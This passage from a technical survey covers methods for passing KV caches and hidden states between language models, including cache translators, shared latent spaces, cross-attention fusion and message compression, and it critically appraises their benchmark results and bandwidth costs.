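A fully translated cache grows with the length of the document. Latent Cache Flow, by Rossi and colleagues, began as a smaller fuser for two models that read the same input. It handles keys and values together because both are projections of the same hidden state. For each token, it compresses the two models' keys and values from 2,304 numbers to 128. A small network processes these numbers, then half of them produce the update for the receiver's key and the other half produce the update for its value. The fuser has 19.4 million parameters, about 4% as many as Cache-to-Cache.

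The smaller fuser scored higher than the released one on all four benchmarks, including 45.2% to 42.5% on MMLU-Redux. It trained for 300 steps in about four and a half hours on one A100. Its good score with such a narrow channel is unsurprising, because most of the original fuser's gain doesn't depend on the sender.

An extension called LCF-X handles cases where the sender and receiver have different inputs. It divides the sender's text into spans, and in each span a learned query attends to the tokens and produces one average key and one average value. A second query combines these across spans into a single key and value for each layer and head of the sender, whatever the length of the text. At every receiver position, the fuser uses this pair as if it came from the partner token and computes the updates as before.

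Rossi and colleagues tested it on two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so they did not test transfer between different models. Each copy got five of the ten paragraphs for a HotpotQA question, including one of the two needed to answer it. In the text baseline, the sender wrote a message of at most 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens. The table gives results for 5,899 questions, as word overlap (F1) and the percentage of exact matches.

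| What the receiver gets | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 24.6 | 14.5 |
| All ten paragraphs | 30.0 | 16.8 |
| Five paragraphs and up to 200 tokens of text | 32.7 | 20.5 |
| Five paragraphs and the pooled cache | 35.1 | 25.3 |

The conference abstract by Rossi and colleagues describes the method as 23% more accurate than text. This is a relative gain, from 20.5% to 25.3%, or 4.8 percentage points. F1 rises by 2.5 points. The first token of the answer arrives 8.5 times sooner than with the longest text message.

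In this test, a single key and value per head outperformed the complete evidence, which communication alone is unlikely to explain. The adapter had trained on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions and could have learned from them how to phrase an answer. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the transfer of information from the adaptation of the receiver.

*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes in a method called XKV. First, XKV pools both models' caches, so the summary can depend on what the receiver's cache already contains. Second, it lets the summaries of different layers attend to one another, after a learned map has matched the two models' depths. Third, each position in the receiver's cache retrieves its own mixture from this shared memory, instead of all positions getting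 the same vector. The translator has 4.55 million parameters and takes about 6 milliseconds.

The tests use five datasets, with the evidence split between the models, and cover all nine ordered pairs of three models. XKV averages 52.4, an adapted LCF-X 49.8 and text 48.9. The text baseline is fairer than a blind summary because the sender knows the question when it writes. The HotpotQA scores follow an odd pattern. Each cell in the table gives F1 for text, then for XKV.

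| Receiver | Qwen3-0.6B sends | Gemma-3-1B sends | Llama-3.2-3B sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 / 40.7 | 25.7 / 41.0 | 32.9 / 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 34.0 / 34.7 | 33.1 / 34.4 | 41.5 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 / 55.0 | 44.5 / 55.1 | 52.0 / 55.7 |

The largest sender helps most with text, by up to eight points, but the choice of sender hardly matters with XKV. Perhaps even a small sender encodes a paragraph well enough, or perhaps most of the gain comes from training the translator on HotpotQA, as the LCF-X results suggest. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations because they include neither a receiver without messages nor a mismatched-message control. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

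### Draft-KV: sending the states of an answer

The methods so far transmit the cache of a document or a question. In Draft-KV, by Wu and colleagues, the sender first writes a draft answer, then transmits only the keys and values at the draft's tokens. Unlike the entries for the question, these states reflect the answer the sender is working out.

At each of a few chosen layers, one linear map converts the sender's keys and another converts its values. The receiver holds the converted entries in a memory separate from its own cache and reads them through an extra attention branch with a learned gate. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as receiver, this takes 1.05 million parameters.

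Training has three stages. The receiver first learns to write out a text from its message alone, which also contains a random key that it can't guess. It then learns to answer general questions from the sender's drafts. The last stage uses science questions from ARC and adds a penalty for harmful messages:

$$\mathcal L=N^M+0.1\,\big[\,N^D-N^R-0.1\,\big]_+$$

$N^M$ is the receiver's loss on the correct answer with the right message, $N^D$ is its loss with a message from another question, and $N^R$ is its loss with no message. If the value in brackets is negative, it is set to zero. For example, if the loss is 1.0 without a message and 1.5 with a wrong one, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.0 − 0.1) = 0.04. If the wrong message raised the loss to only 1.05, there would be no penalty.

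On MMLU-Redux, the receiver scored 78.0% with the right messages, 36.4% with messages from other questions and 37.5% with none. The gap of almost 42 points between right and wrong messages shows that the gain depends on what the sender computed. The wrong messages lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, partly because of the penalty. Accuracy also rose with a stronger sender, from 46.1% with a 0.6B model to 78.0% with the 8B model.

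The text baseline passes on the same draft in words. Draft-KV beat it in 33 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, by 5.9 points on average. The two methods are closely matched in content, but only the latent version was trained on ARC. Draft-KV also keeps the main drawback of text, which is that the sender has to write the draft. In most of these tests both models saw the question, so the sender could have answered alone. Wu and colleagues also split the evidence for HotpotQA and a similar dataset between the models, and report that the two models together can then beat either one alone.

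### Handing over a conversation

Like cache reuse between related models, cache translation can be used just to save reading time, for example when a service moves a long conversation from a small model to a larger one.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, use a mixture of translators to convert the cache for a receiver that has not read the text. A gate scores several translation networks for each token, picks the highest-scoring few and averages their outputs, weighted by score. If it picks two networks with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

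The method translates only a window of layers. When Lee and colleagues moved a six-layer window up through the network in a test between copies of GPT-2, the loss first fell and then rose. Errors in low layers grow as they move toward the output, while the receiver has few layers left to correct errors in high ones. An additional loss therefore trains the receiver's later states to follow those it would have had after reading the text.

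Caches translated between Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B gave receivers an average accuracy of 57.6% on closed questions, or 95% of their accuracy when they read the text. When receivers had to extract an answer from a passage, they scored 121% of their score with text, which again points to an effect of training. The paper also reports accuracies 1.5 times those of the best competing method, but one competitor scored 0% even between two copies of Llama, so its setup may have been faulty. Ten agents from two model families reused translated caches in a discussion, and the memory these caches took up did not grow with the number of agents.

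### Newer models without an ordinary cache

All these methods assume that every layer stores a key and a value for each token. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, surveyed the most popular families of open models and found that within a year all except Meta's had moved their newest model away from this design. They worked out a translation for three of the replacements:

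| What a layer stores | Recent examples | How to translate it |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed vector per token (multi-head latent attention) | Mistral Small 4, Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3 | A linear map for each layer |
| A recurrent state of fixed size | Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3 | Copy and correct it, or rebuild it |
| An extra index key that selects which tokens attention reads | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Predict it from the translated key and the token's embedding |

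Many of these models combine two or three kinds of layer. A token-by-token map can't produce a recurrent layer's state. If both models have states of the same shape, the software copies the sender's state *S* and multiplies it by a fitted matrix on each side, giving *ASB*. If the sender has no such state, a network predicts the inputs that the receiver's layer would have had for each token, and the layer computes its state from them.

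When a cache was translated in either direction between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, whose states have the same shape, the receiver did as well as it did after reading the text, except for a 6% rate of refusals carried over from the sender. With 32,000 tokens, the receiver began its answer after 0.2 seconds instead of 6.8. Kvedaras and Rasymas also translated from Kimi-VL, whose layers all store compressed vectors, to Kimi-Linear, which mixes such layers with recurrent ones. The receiver at first found only 9% of the short facts hidden in long texts. It found 99%, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, when they recovered each token's identity from the sender's first layer and gave the translator the receiver's embedding of that token. Swarm Telepathy supplies the tokens from the start.

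In a longer conversation, the translator should process each segment only once, because quality collapsed when the software repeatedly translated the whole history between the two Kimi models. The evidence for the index-key recipe comes from one pair of models, one direction and one training run. Translation of DeepSeek-V4's compressed blocks and Nemotron 3's Mamba-2 states remains untested.

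## Connecting several different models

The translators described so far each connect one sender to one receiver. Connecting every pair of *N* models in both directions this way takes *N*(*N* − 1) adapters. If all the models use one shared space instead, each needs only one adapter into the space and one out of it, for a total of 2*N*.

Connecting ten models takes 90 adapters with separate connections and 20 with a shared space. Adding an eleventh model would take 20 more adapters with separate connections, but only two with a shared space. If each adapter had 300 million parameters, like the Swarm Telepathy translator, the 90 adapters would have 27 billion parameters in total. With three models, both designs need six adapters.

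### CALM: cross-attention between frozen models

*LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, an early method for joining frozen models. CALM feeds the hidden states of a small specialist model, the sender, into the computation of a larger general model, the receiver. Both models process the same text.

CALM uses every fourth layer of the sender and pairs these with evenly spaced layers of the receiver. If the sender had 24 layers and the receiver 36, sender layers 4, 8, ..., 24 would connect to receiver layers 6, 12, ..., 36. At each connection, a linear map *P* converts the sender's hidden states $H_S$ to the receiver's width. A cross-attention layer then takes its queries from the receiver's states $H_R$ and its keys and values from the converted states. For one attention head:

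$$H_R'=H_R+\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W^O$$

$$Q=H_RW^Q,\qquad K=P(H_S)\,W^K,\qquad V=P(H_S)\,W^V$$

The receiver's next layer continues from $H_R'$. Training changes only *P* and the four matrices *W*. Each new token of the answer goes to both models, so the sender has to run until the answer is complete.

In the simplest experiment, the sender had memorized a number for each of 25,000 short strings. It could replace the strings in an expression with their numbers 98.1% of the time, but it could barely calculate. The receiver had never seen the strings, but it solved 73.7% of the expressions when they were written with plain numbers. Neither model alone solved more than 0.7% of the expressions written with strings, but the combined system solved 84.3%. The training examples covered only a fifth of the strings, so the system must have obtained the other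 numbers from the sender. With plain numbers, the combined system scored 72.0%, slightly below the receiver alone, so training did not improve the receiver's arithmetic in general.

Two further experiments used specialist models for rare languages and for code. The table compares CALM with three alternatives. Translation and code explanation are scored by character overlap with a reference, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers. LoRA adds as many trainable parameters as CALM but no second model.

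| System | Translation | Math, rare languages | Math, common languages | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Explaining code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 60.5 | 21.4 | 33.1 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| CALM with an untrained sender | 58.8 | 17.8 | 28.5 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 32.1 |
| Receiver with LoRA | 59.2 | 20.9 | 31.2 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 32.6 |
| Receiver trained on the specialist's data | 62.1 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 43.0 | 29.0 |

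Training the receiver directly on the specialist's data works better than CALM for translation and for writing code, by almost 11 points on MBPP for the latter, but it damages the receiver's other abilities. CALM avoids this damage because it keeps the receiver's weights frozen.

Bansal and colleagues tested CALM with an untrained sender and concluded that the gains come from the specialist, not from the added parameters. The MBPP results support this, since adding an untrained sender lowers the receiver's score below the 28.6% it gets alone. On HumanEval, however, the receiver alone scores 16.4%, and an untrained sender provides 3.7 of the 6.1 points that CALM adds. The specialist's training accounts for the other 2.4 points, or about four of the 164 problems.

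### Mixture of Thoughts: a router and a primary model

CALM always connects the same two models. Ashley, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Thoughts*, choose the models anew for each question from a pool of seven, all with seven or eight billion parameters:

1. A frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, from which a small network, the router, computes a score for each model.
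2. The three models with the highest scores process the question. The one with the top score is the primary model, which writes the answer.
3. The software divides each model's layers into eight equal blocks. After each block, a linear projector converts the hidden states of all three models into vectors of 2,048 numbers.
4. The primary model's vectors attend to those of all three models, including its own. A second projector converts the result back to the primary model's width, and the software adds it to that model's hidden states.

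These exchanges continue during decoding. The other two models generate their own continuations, which the user never sees, so that the primary model can attend to their latest states. The models stay frozen, and the router, projectors and attention layers have about 1.5 billion trainable parameters.

The strongest baseline for Mixture of Thoughts is Avengers, a system that sends each question to suitable models and has them vote. On five benchmarks whose training questions Mixture of Thoughts had seen, it averages 60.53% and Avengers averages 60.30%. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, Mixture of Thoughts averages 47.92% and Avengers averages 46.56%. The published gains of 0.38% and 2.92% are relative, and amount to 0.23 and 1.36 percentage points.

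The paper gives no error margins, and the smaller gain could easily be noise. One of the five benchmarks, HumanEval, has only about 49 test problems after the split into training and test data. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single Chinese exam, C-Eval. Still, the lead persisted, at 0.42 and 1.95 points, when Ashley and colleagues tested the system on benchmarks it had not been trained on.

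The best single model averages 54.6% on the familiar benchmarks, about six points below the full system. Most of this gap probably comes from choosing the right model, since using whichever of the seven models is best on each benchmark would already give 58.7%. Without the cross-attention, the system scores 58.1%, which suggests that exchanging hidden states adds about two points. This ablation also removes the primary model's extra attention to its own states, so the other models' hidden states may contribute less than that.

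Two of the paper's experiments give inconsistent results for smaller pools. In one, a pool of six models scores 46.5% on HumanEval, but in the other, removing any one of the seven models still leaves a score of at least 52.3%.

### A shared space for KV caches

In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) give each model one adapter that writes its KV cache into a shared space and another that reads from it. The shared representation has a fixed size per token and isn't divided into layers. The reading adapter rebuilds the layers its model needs, so a model with 4 layers can exchange caches with one with 16. Each adapter is a transformer about a quarter the size of its model.

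For training, model *i* reads the first *s* tokens of a text of length τ. Its cache $C^{\,i}$ passes through the shared space to model *j*, which has to predict the remaining tokens:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i,j}\ \sum_{t=s+1}^{\tau}\log p_j\!\left(x_t\mid T^{\,j}_{\text{out}}\big(T^{\,i}_{\text{in}}(C^{\,i}_{1:s})\big),\,x_{s+1:t-1}\right)$$

The sum includes paths from a model back to itself, so ten models would have 20 adapters but 100 paths to train. Dery and colleagues found that training doesn't have to use every path at each step. With three models and one path per step, the average loss was 3.53, compared with 3.46 when the models read the text themselves.

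Dense alignment and Swarm Telepathy both begin training by reconstructing the receiver's cache. Here, adding a reconstruction loss made predictions worse. In one direction between two English models, it raised the prediction loss from 3.41 to as much as 3.63.

The method worked for two checkpoints of one model, a Russian and a Spanish specialist, three models with different random starting weights, and models of 100 and 400 million parameters. In these groups, translated caches performed nearly as well as the receiver's own caches, or better. A cache translated into the shared space and back to the same model could also outperform the original, so part of the gain comes from the adapters' extra computation, as with Cache-to-Cache.

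The shared space can also transfer a learned skill between models. A soft prompt is a soft prefix trained to make a model perform one task. After further training of the adapters, soft prompts learned on one model worked on another, though not quite as well as prompts learned directly on that model. All these models were small and shared a tokenizer. Apart from the soft-prompt test, the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text.

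### ThoughtComm: separating shared and private "thoughts"

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, assume that a shared space already exists and try to infer it. In their method, ThoughtComm, *H* is a long vector that joins the last hidden states of all agents. The assumption is that an unknown function *f* produces it from a set of hidden variables *Z*, which the paper calls thoughts:

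$$H=f(Z)$$

In the paper's example, two agents decide how to get to the airport. One thinks of luggage and speed and chooses a car, while the other thinks of speed and punctuality and chooses a train. The table marks the thoughts that affect each agent's hidden state, which are those for which the corresponding derivatives of *f* are not all zero.

| | Luggage | Speed | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
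| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | yes |

Speed is a shared thought, and the other two are private. To recover such a table, an autoencoder learns to compress *H* into estimated thoughts $\hat Z$ and to rebuild *H* from them with a function $\hat f$. A penalty on the derivatives of $\hat f$ favors solutions in which each thought affects few states:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert H-\hat f(\hat Z)\rVert_2^2+\lVert J_{\hat f}\rVert_1$$

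The identifiability theorems give conditions under which the method recovers the true structure. Under those conditions, the estimated variables separate the thoughts that any two agents share from their private ones, and show which agents depend on which thoughts. The order of the variables remains arbitrary, and two thoughts that the same agents share, such as speed and cost, may stay mixed together.

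The theorems require that *f* is invertible and twice differentiable, that its derivatives vary enough to reveal every dependence, and that the estimated model matches the distribution of *H* exactly. Zheng and colleagues recovered the known variables used to generate artificial data. It is unknown whether real hidden states meet these conditions. An exact match would also require unlimited data, but the autoencoder for language models was trained on only 500 questions per benchmark.

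After each round of debate, every agent gets a prefix, usually a single vector, made from the thoughts that already affect its own state, weighted by how many agents share them. The prefix leaves out the other agents' private thoughts, so the first agent in the example never receives "punctuality", the one consideration it had missed. The network that produces the prefix is trained only to keep the agent's text fluent and close to what it would write without a message, so it isn't rewarded for passing on useful information.

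The reported gains are therefore surprising. With three agents based on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the MATH problems was 93.0%, compared with 75.8% for agents fine-tuned through debate and 43.6% for a single answer. On GSM8K, the scores were 85.0%, 84.2% and 67.4%. The single-answer score on MATH may be too low, since the smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 45.8%. The paper has no control using plain-text debate or mismatched messages to show what the prefix contributes. It also reports results for one base model at a time, so it does not show that the method can connect different models.

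### The Vision Wormhole: messages through the image input

Vision-language models convert an image into a series of vectors and place them among the embeddings of the text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, use these image positions to deliver hidden states from other models:

1. The sender reads its task, then repeatedly feeds its last hidden state back as its next input, as in LatentMAS.
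2. An encoder compresses the resulting sequence into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers.
3. One affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts these vectors to the coordinates of a chosen reference model, and another converts them to the receiver's.
4. The receiver's decoder turns them into a pattern Δ for the image positions. The software adds this to the embeddings $\bar X$ of a fixed dummy image, scaled by a learned gate *g* between 0 and 1:

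$$X=\bar X+g\,\Delta$$

Each model has an encoder and a decoder, together called a codec, which are trained without the other models. The model processes a short text twice, first normally and then only through the image positions. Training adjusts the codec until both versions produce a similar hidden state and next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt. Afterwards, all encoders process the same 300 texts, and ridge regression fits the affine maps. Ten models need ten codecs and 18 maps, since the reference model needs no maps.

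Liu's survey calls this the first method for fully different architectures, but Cache-to-Cache had already connected Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in 2025.

The tests used the chain of planner, critic, refiner and judge with four small models from different families. Over six teams and nine benchmarks, the Vision Wormhole averaged 6.0 points higher than text communication and ran 1.69 times as fast. Each AIME exam, with 30 problems, counts as much in the average score as ARC-Easy, with 2,376 questions.

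The next table gives average accuracy in percent for two teams in which Qwen3-VL-2B is both critic and judge. The last two columns differ in the number of texts available for training the codecs.

| Planner and refiner | Text | Vision Wormhole, 3,000 texts | Vision Wormhole, 90 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.7 | 54.5 | 51.7 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 45.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |

With Gemma and 3,000 texts, the Vision Wormhole scores lower than text communication on five of the nine benchmarks. Text communication would average 1.1 points higher if the two AIME exams were excluded. With SmolVLM2, the Vision Wormhole scores higher on all nine benchmarks.

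Changing the partner matters much less with latent messages than with text. This may be because the judge, which also reads the question, relies mostly on its own reasoning and barely uses the latent message. A weak partner's latent message would then do little harm, whereas its written mistakes could mislead the judge.

A retrieval test shows that latent messages can carry some specific content. One copy of Gemma read a list of questions and answers, and a second copy had to pick the answer to one of the questions. With 64 irrelevant entries in the list, the second copy succeeded in 26.7% of cases with a latent message and 3.3% with a text note of at most 256 tokens. With one irrelevant entry, text was better, at 91.1% to 64.4%. As a control, Liu and colleagues also tested messages made from the wrong text, using separately trained codecs. The receiver's next-token probabilities were then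 two to three times as far from those it computes after reading the correct text as they were with matching messages.

The image positions themselves seem to help. When Qwen received messages through ordinary text positions instead, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 34.4% to 27.0% on MedQA. However, every receiver must be able to process images.

### Adding a model to the pool

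A shared space is most useful if a new model can join without retraining the others. The methods differ in what adding a model would require and in how far their papers tested it.

| Method | What a new model needs | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | New maps and cross-attention for each connection | No test with more than two models |
| Mixture of Thoughts | Its own projectors and a router that can score it | Only removing models |
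| Shared KV-cache space | Two adapters | A fourth model joined three others |
| ThoughtComm | A new autoencoder, because the old one expects a fixed set of agents | None |
| Vision Wormhole | One codec and two affine maps | Separately trained codecs worked together in teams of two and four models |

Only Dery and colleagues added a model while keeping the existing adapters frozen. They started with three 100-million-parameter models and trained adapters for a fourth using only its connections to models 2 and 3. Models 1 and 4 could then exchange caches in both directions, and predictions were only slightly worse than on the trained paths. This would have failed if the adapters had learned a separate code for each pair of models. The test was easy, though, because the four models differed only in their random starting weights.

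In the Vision Wormhole, no codec depends on another model, so a new model could join in the same way. Its four-model team scored 72.7% on 128 GSM8K questions, against 57.8% when the same models communicated through text. This is evidence that separately trained codecs are compatible, but Liu and colleagues did not add a model to a finished pool.

### Why separately trained models might be compatible

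Models that learn to predict similar text have to distinguish many of the same things, such as people, places and grammatical roles. They may therefore arrange these in similar ways, even if each model uses its own coordinates. Dery and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks trained on the same data differ by little more than a linear map.

They tested this with two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. When one model read the text itself, its prediction loss was 3.09, about as uncertain as choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. When it used the other model's cache unchanged, the loss rose to 4.94, equivalent to about 140 tokens. Converting the cache with a linear map brought the loss back to 3.09, and the largest nonlinear adapters lowered it to 3.06. The result supports a linear relationship, but the linear adapters had 269 million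 parameters in total, more than either model.

The affine maps in the Vision Wormhole suggest that different model families are also somewhat similar. Maps fitted to correctly paired texts brought the receiver's predictions two to three times closer to their target than maps fitted to shuffled pairs.

Another measurement in the same paper is less convincing. It compares Qwen's and Gemma's representations of 1,000 image captions using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 for sets of points with the same shape. An affine map raised the score from 0.26 to 0.84. But Liu and colleagues fitted the map on the same captions, and with 1,024 input coordinates for 1,000 captions, it could have produced a high score even for unrelated representations. Even so, the converted vector was closest to the correct caption in only 10% of cases.

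Transfers with simple maps often fail. Liu and colleagues ran a public extension of LatentMAS that connects different models, using Qwen and Gemma, and it solved none of 256 GSM8K problems, though they were testing it as a competitor to their own method. In the Pythia experiment, mapped hidden states pointed in almost the same direction as the receiver's own but still ruined its answers. Small differences can evidently have large effects on later layers.

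A trained translator that works is only weak evidence that two models' latent spaces are similar, since a large nonlinear network can also connect spaces that are arranged quite differently. Comparing how well the same kind of adapter works for different pairs of models is more informative. In the Swarm Telepathy experiments, dense alignment did much worse from Qwen to Llama than between two Qwen models, which suggests that models are more compatible within a family than across families.

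## Shrinking the message and working out whether it saves time

A latent message can save computation, but it is much larger than the text it replaces. Qwen3-8B's KV cache has the same shape as Qwen3-4B's, so it also takes 147,456 bytes per token. One hidden state has 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes, an eighteenth as much. A text token needs at most four bytes if the system sends its vocabulary ID. The table gives the size of a 1,000-token message in each form and the time to send it over three connections.

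| Form | Size | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 300 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 147 MB | 0.12 s | 1.2 s | 3.9 s |
| One hidden state per token | 8.2 MB | 0.007 s | 0.07 s | 0.2 s |
| Token numbers | 4 kB | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |

A single grafted activation is only 8 kilobytes in total, so its transfer time rarely matters.

### The break-even rule

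Liu gives the condition for a latent message to save time:

$$\frac{S}{B}+T_{\text{start}}+T_{\text{convert}}+T_{\text{insert}}<T_{\text{saved}}$$

The left side contains the message size *S* divided by the bandwidth *B*, and the times needed to set up the transfer, convert the message, and insert it into the receiver's computation. The right side is the time the models would otherwise spend writing and reading text.

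Suppose one copy of Qwen3-8B has read a 1,000-token document that another copy needs. The first copy could send its cache, forward the document, or write a 100-token summary. Reading the document takes about 53 milliseconds, if Qwen3-8B is as fast as Llama-3-8B was in the Swarm Telepathy experiments. Writing the summary takes two seconds at an assumed 20 milliseconds per token. Converting and inserting the cache takes little time when the models are identical, so the table includes only the time to transfer it.

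| Setting | Sending the cache | Compared with forwarding the document (0.05 s) | Compared with a written summary (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies on one chip | almost 0 s | faster | faster |
| Two servers, 10 gigabits per second | 0.12 s | slower | faster |
| Two devices, 300 megabits per second | 3.9 s | slower | slower |

If both models run on the same chip, the receiver can read the sender's KV cache directly from memory. If they run on different servers, sending the cache is worthwhile only when the sender would otherwise have to generate text.

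Slower devices also take longer to process text, so sending the cache saves more processing time, but usually not enough to make up for the time spent sending it. *QKVShare* (Honavar and GVSL, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B took 1.03 seconds to process 3,877 tokens on a laptop. The cache for those tokens is about 508 megabytes and would take 13.6 seconds to send at 300 megabits per second.

Dividing the cache size by the reading time gives the bandwidth at which sending the cache and forwarding the text take equally long. With the Swarm Telepathy timings for Llama-3-8B, that bandwidth is about 20 gigabits per second for 1,000 tokens and 8 for 64,000. It falls for longer inputs because the cache grows in proportion to the text, while attention makes reading time grow faster. Cache transfer can therefore save time over slower connections when the input is long.

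A system can also send part of the cache and recompute the rest. Liu describes a simulated scheme that does this when a user's session moves from one mobile base station to another. In the two-server example, the receiver could read the first 690 tokens while the cache entries for the other 310 arrive. Each task would take about 37 milliseconds, compared with 53 for reading all 1,000 tokens.

### Sending fewer tokens

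*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* compresses the cache that agents pass along the LatentMAS chain. After an agent has taken its 40 latent steps, the software adds up the attention from these steps to each token of the agent's prompt. For each head in each layer, it keeps the cache entries of the 32 tokens with the highest totals. The next agent receives these entries, the entries from the latent steps, and everything inherited from earlier agents. This keeps 10% to 20% of the prompt entries and reduces the volume sent from 290 to about 62 megabytes.

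Deleting entries also removes what their values would have added to the attention output. A correction called Orthogonal BackFill restores some of it. If the columns of *Q* are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the retained values, the part of the deleted values that the retained ones can't express is

$$R=V_{\text{del}}-V_{\text{del}}\,QQ^\top$$

The software takes an attention-weighted average of the rows of *R* and keeps only its component along a few main directions. It multiplies the result by the ratio of attention on deleted tokens to attention on retained ones, then adds it to every retained value.

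Suppose a retained token has the value (1, 0) and 80% of the attention, and a deleted one has the value (3, 2) and 20%. The full output would be (1.4, 0.4), and deletion changes it to (1, 0). The part of (3, 2) perpendicular to the retained value is (0, 2). The correction multiplies this part by 0.2/0.8 and adds the result, (0, 0.5), to the output. This gives (1, 0.5), which is closer to the original. A factor of 0.2 instead of 0.25 would have matched the original in that direction. The overshoot grows as the retained tokens receive less of the attention, which may explain why the correction lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks tested when only four tokens were kept.

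The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven benchmarks and three runs. It leaves out the two AIME exams, whose scores varied too much between runs.

| Message | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70.9 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| 32 prompt tokens per agent | 68.1 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| 32 prompt tokens, with BackFill | 69.6 | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| Latent steps only | 65.9 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

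Compression lowers accuracy only slightly with the two larger models. BackFill recovers about half of the lost accuracy at 4B and none at 8B, and its gain at 14B comes almost entirely from HumanEval+.

This selection depends only on the sender's attention, which may not match what the receiver needs. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), the receiver therefore sends its question first. The sender processes the question after its own text, and the method, CacheBack, keeps the tokens that the question attends to most. It gives extra weight to tokens whose attention comes from a small part of the question, because a plain average over the question's words would undervalue a passage that matters to only one word, such as the name of one state in a question about five.

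In the tests, three senders each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and the receiver had to combine facts from all of them. With Qwen3-8B and a quarter of the tokens kept, the receiver fully answered 55.3% of 50 questions, compared with 40.7% when the senders wrote reports for the same question. Accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when Rossi and colleagues kept a sixteenth of the tokens and selected them with an unrelated question.

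CacheBack sends each selected token as an input embedding, and the receiver computes the cache. The receiver could look up the same embeddings from token IDs, so the message is mostly an excerpt from the articles, plus 40 latent vectors per sender. Sending token IDs instead of embeddings for the text cuts the transfer time from 664 to 9 milliseconds at 300 megabits per second.

### Sending fewer layers

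*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduces KITE, which sends the cache of a single layer. To choose the layer, the software first runs the last agent, the solver, with the full cache and records its last-layer hidden states. It then repeats the run with only one layer's cache at a time, forcing the solver to write the same tokens. The chosen layer is the one with the smallest average squared difference:

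$$D_l=\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t^{\text{full}}-h_t^{\,l}\right\rVert^2$$

*T* is the number of tokens and *d* is the model's width. This calibration is done once per model, using 350 medical and math questions, and selects layer 17 for Qwen3-4B. Agents also feed their latent steps back in at the chosen layer, which skips the layers below it.

For Qwen3-8B, one layer's keys and values take up 4,096 bytes per token, half as much as a hidden state. The table gives this model's accuracy in percent.

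| Benchmark | Text | All 36 layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.6 | 80.5 | 88.4 |
| MBPP+ | 79.3 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.0 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 36.6 | 53.3 |

Sending one layer of the cache scores higher than sending all 36 on every benchmark, but text beats one layer on six of the seven and the full cache on all seven. Text also beats the full cache on all seven with Qwen3-4B. This contradicts the original LatentMAS results, where the full cache usually did slightly better than text. The difference comes mainly from the text chain, which scored only 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 80.5% on HumanEval+ in the original tests with Qwen3-8B.

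The paper's comparison of message sizes is unfair to text because it counts the numbers in each token's embedding. On ARC-Easy, this gives 7.1 million numbers for text and 2.8 million for KITE. A real system would send the text as about 7 kilobytes of token IDs, while KITE's message takes 5.6 megabytes.

### Using fewer bits

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 levels. If a group of numbers runs from −1.5 to 1.5, the levels are 0.2 apart, and 0.43 rounds to 0.5. The cache shrinks to about a quarter of its 16-bit size, plus a little space to store each group's range.

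Honavar and GVSL passed caches along chains of agents solving 150 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.1-8B. After two handoffs, accuracy was 81.3% with 16-bit caches and 82.0% with 4-bit caches. After five, it was 72.7% with 16-bit caches and 76.7% with 4-bit caches. With so few problems, neither difference is meaningful, but using 4-bit caches did no obvious harm. Giving more bits to the tokens the next agent would probably need was not clearly better than giving them to the tokens most important to the sender.

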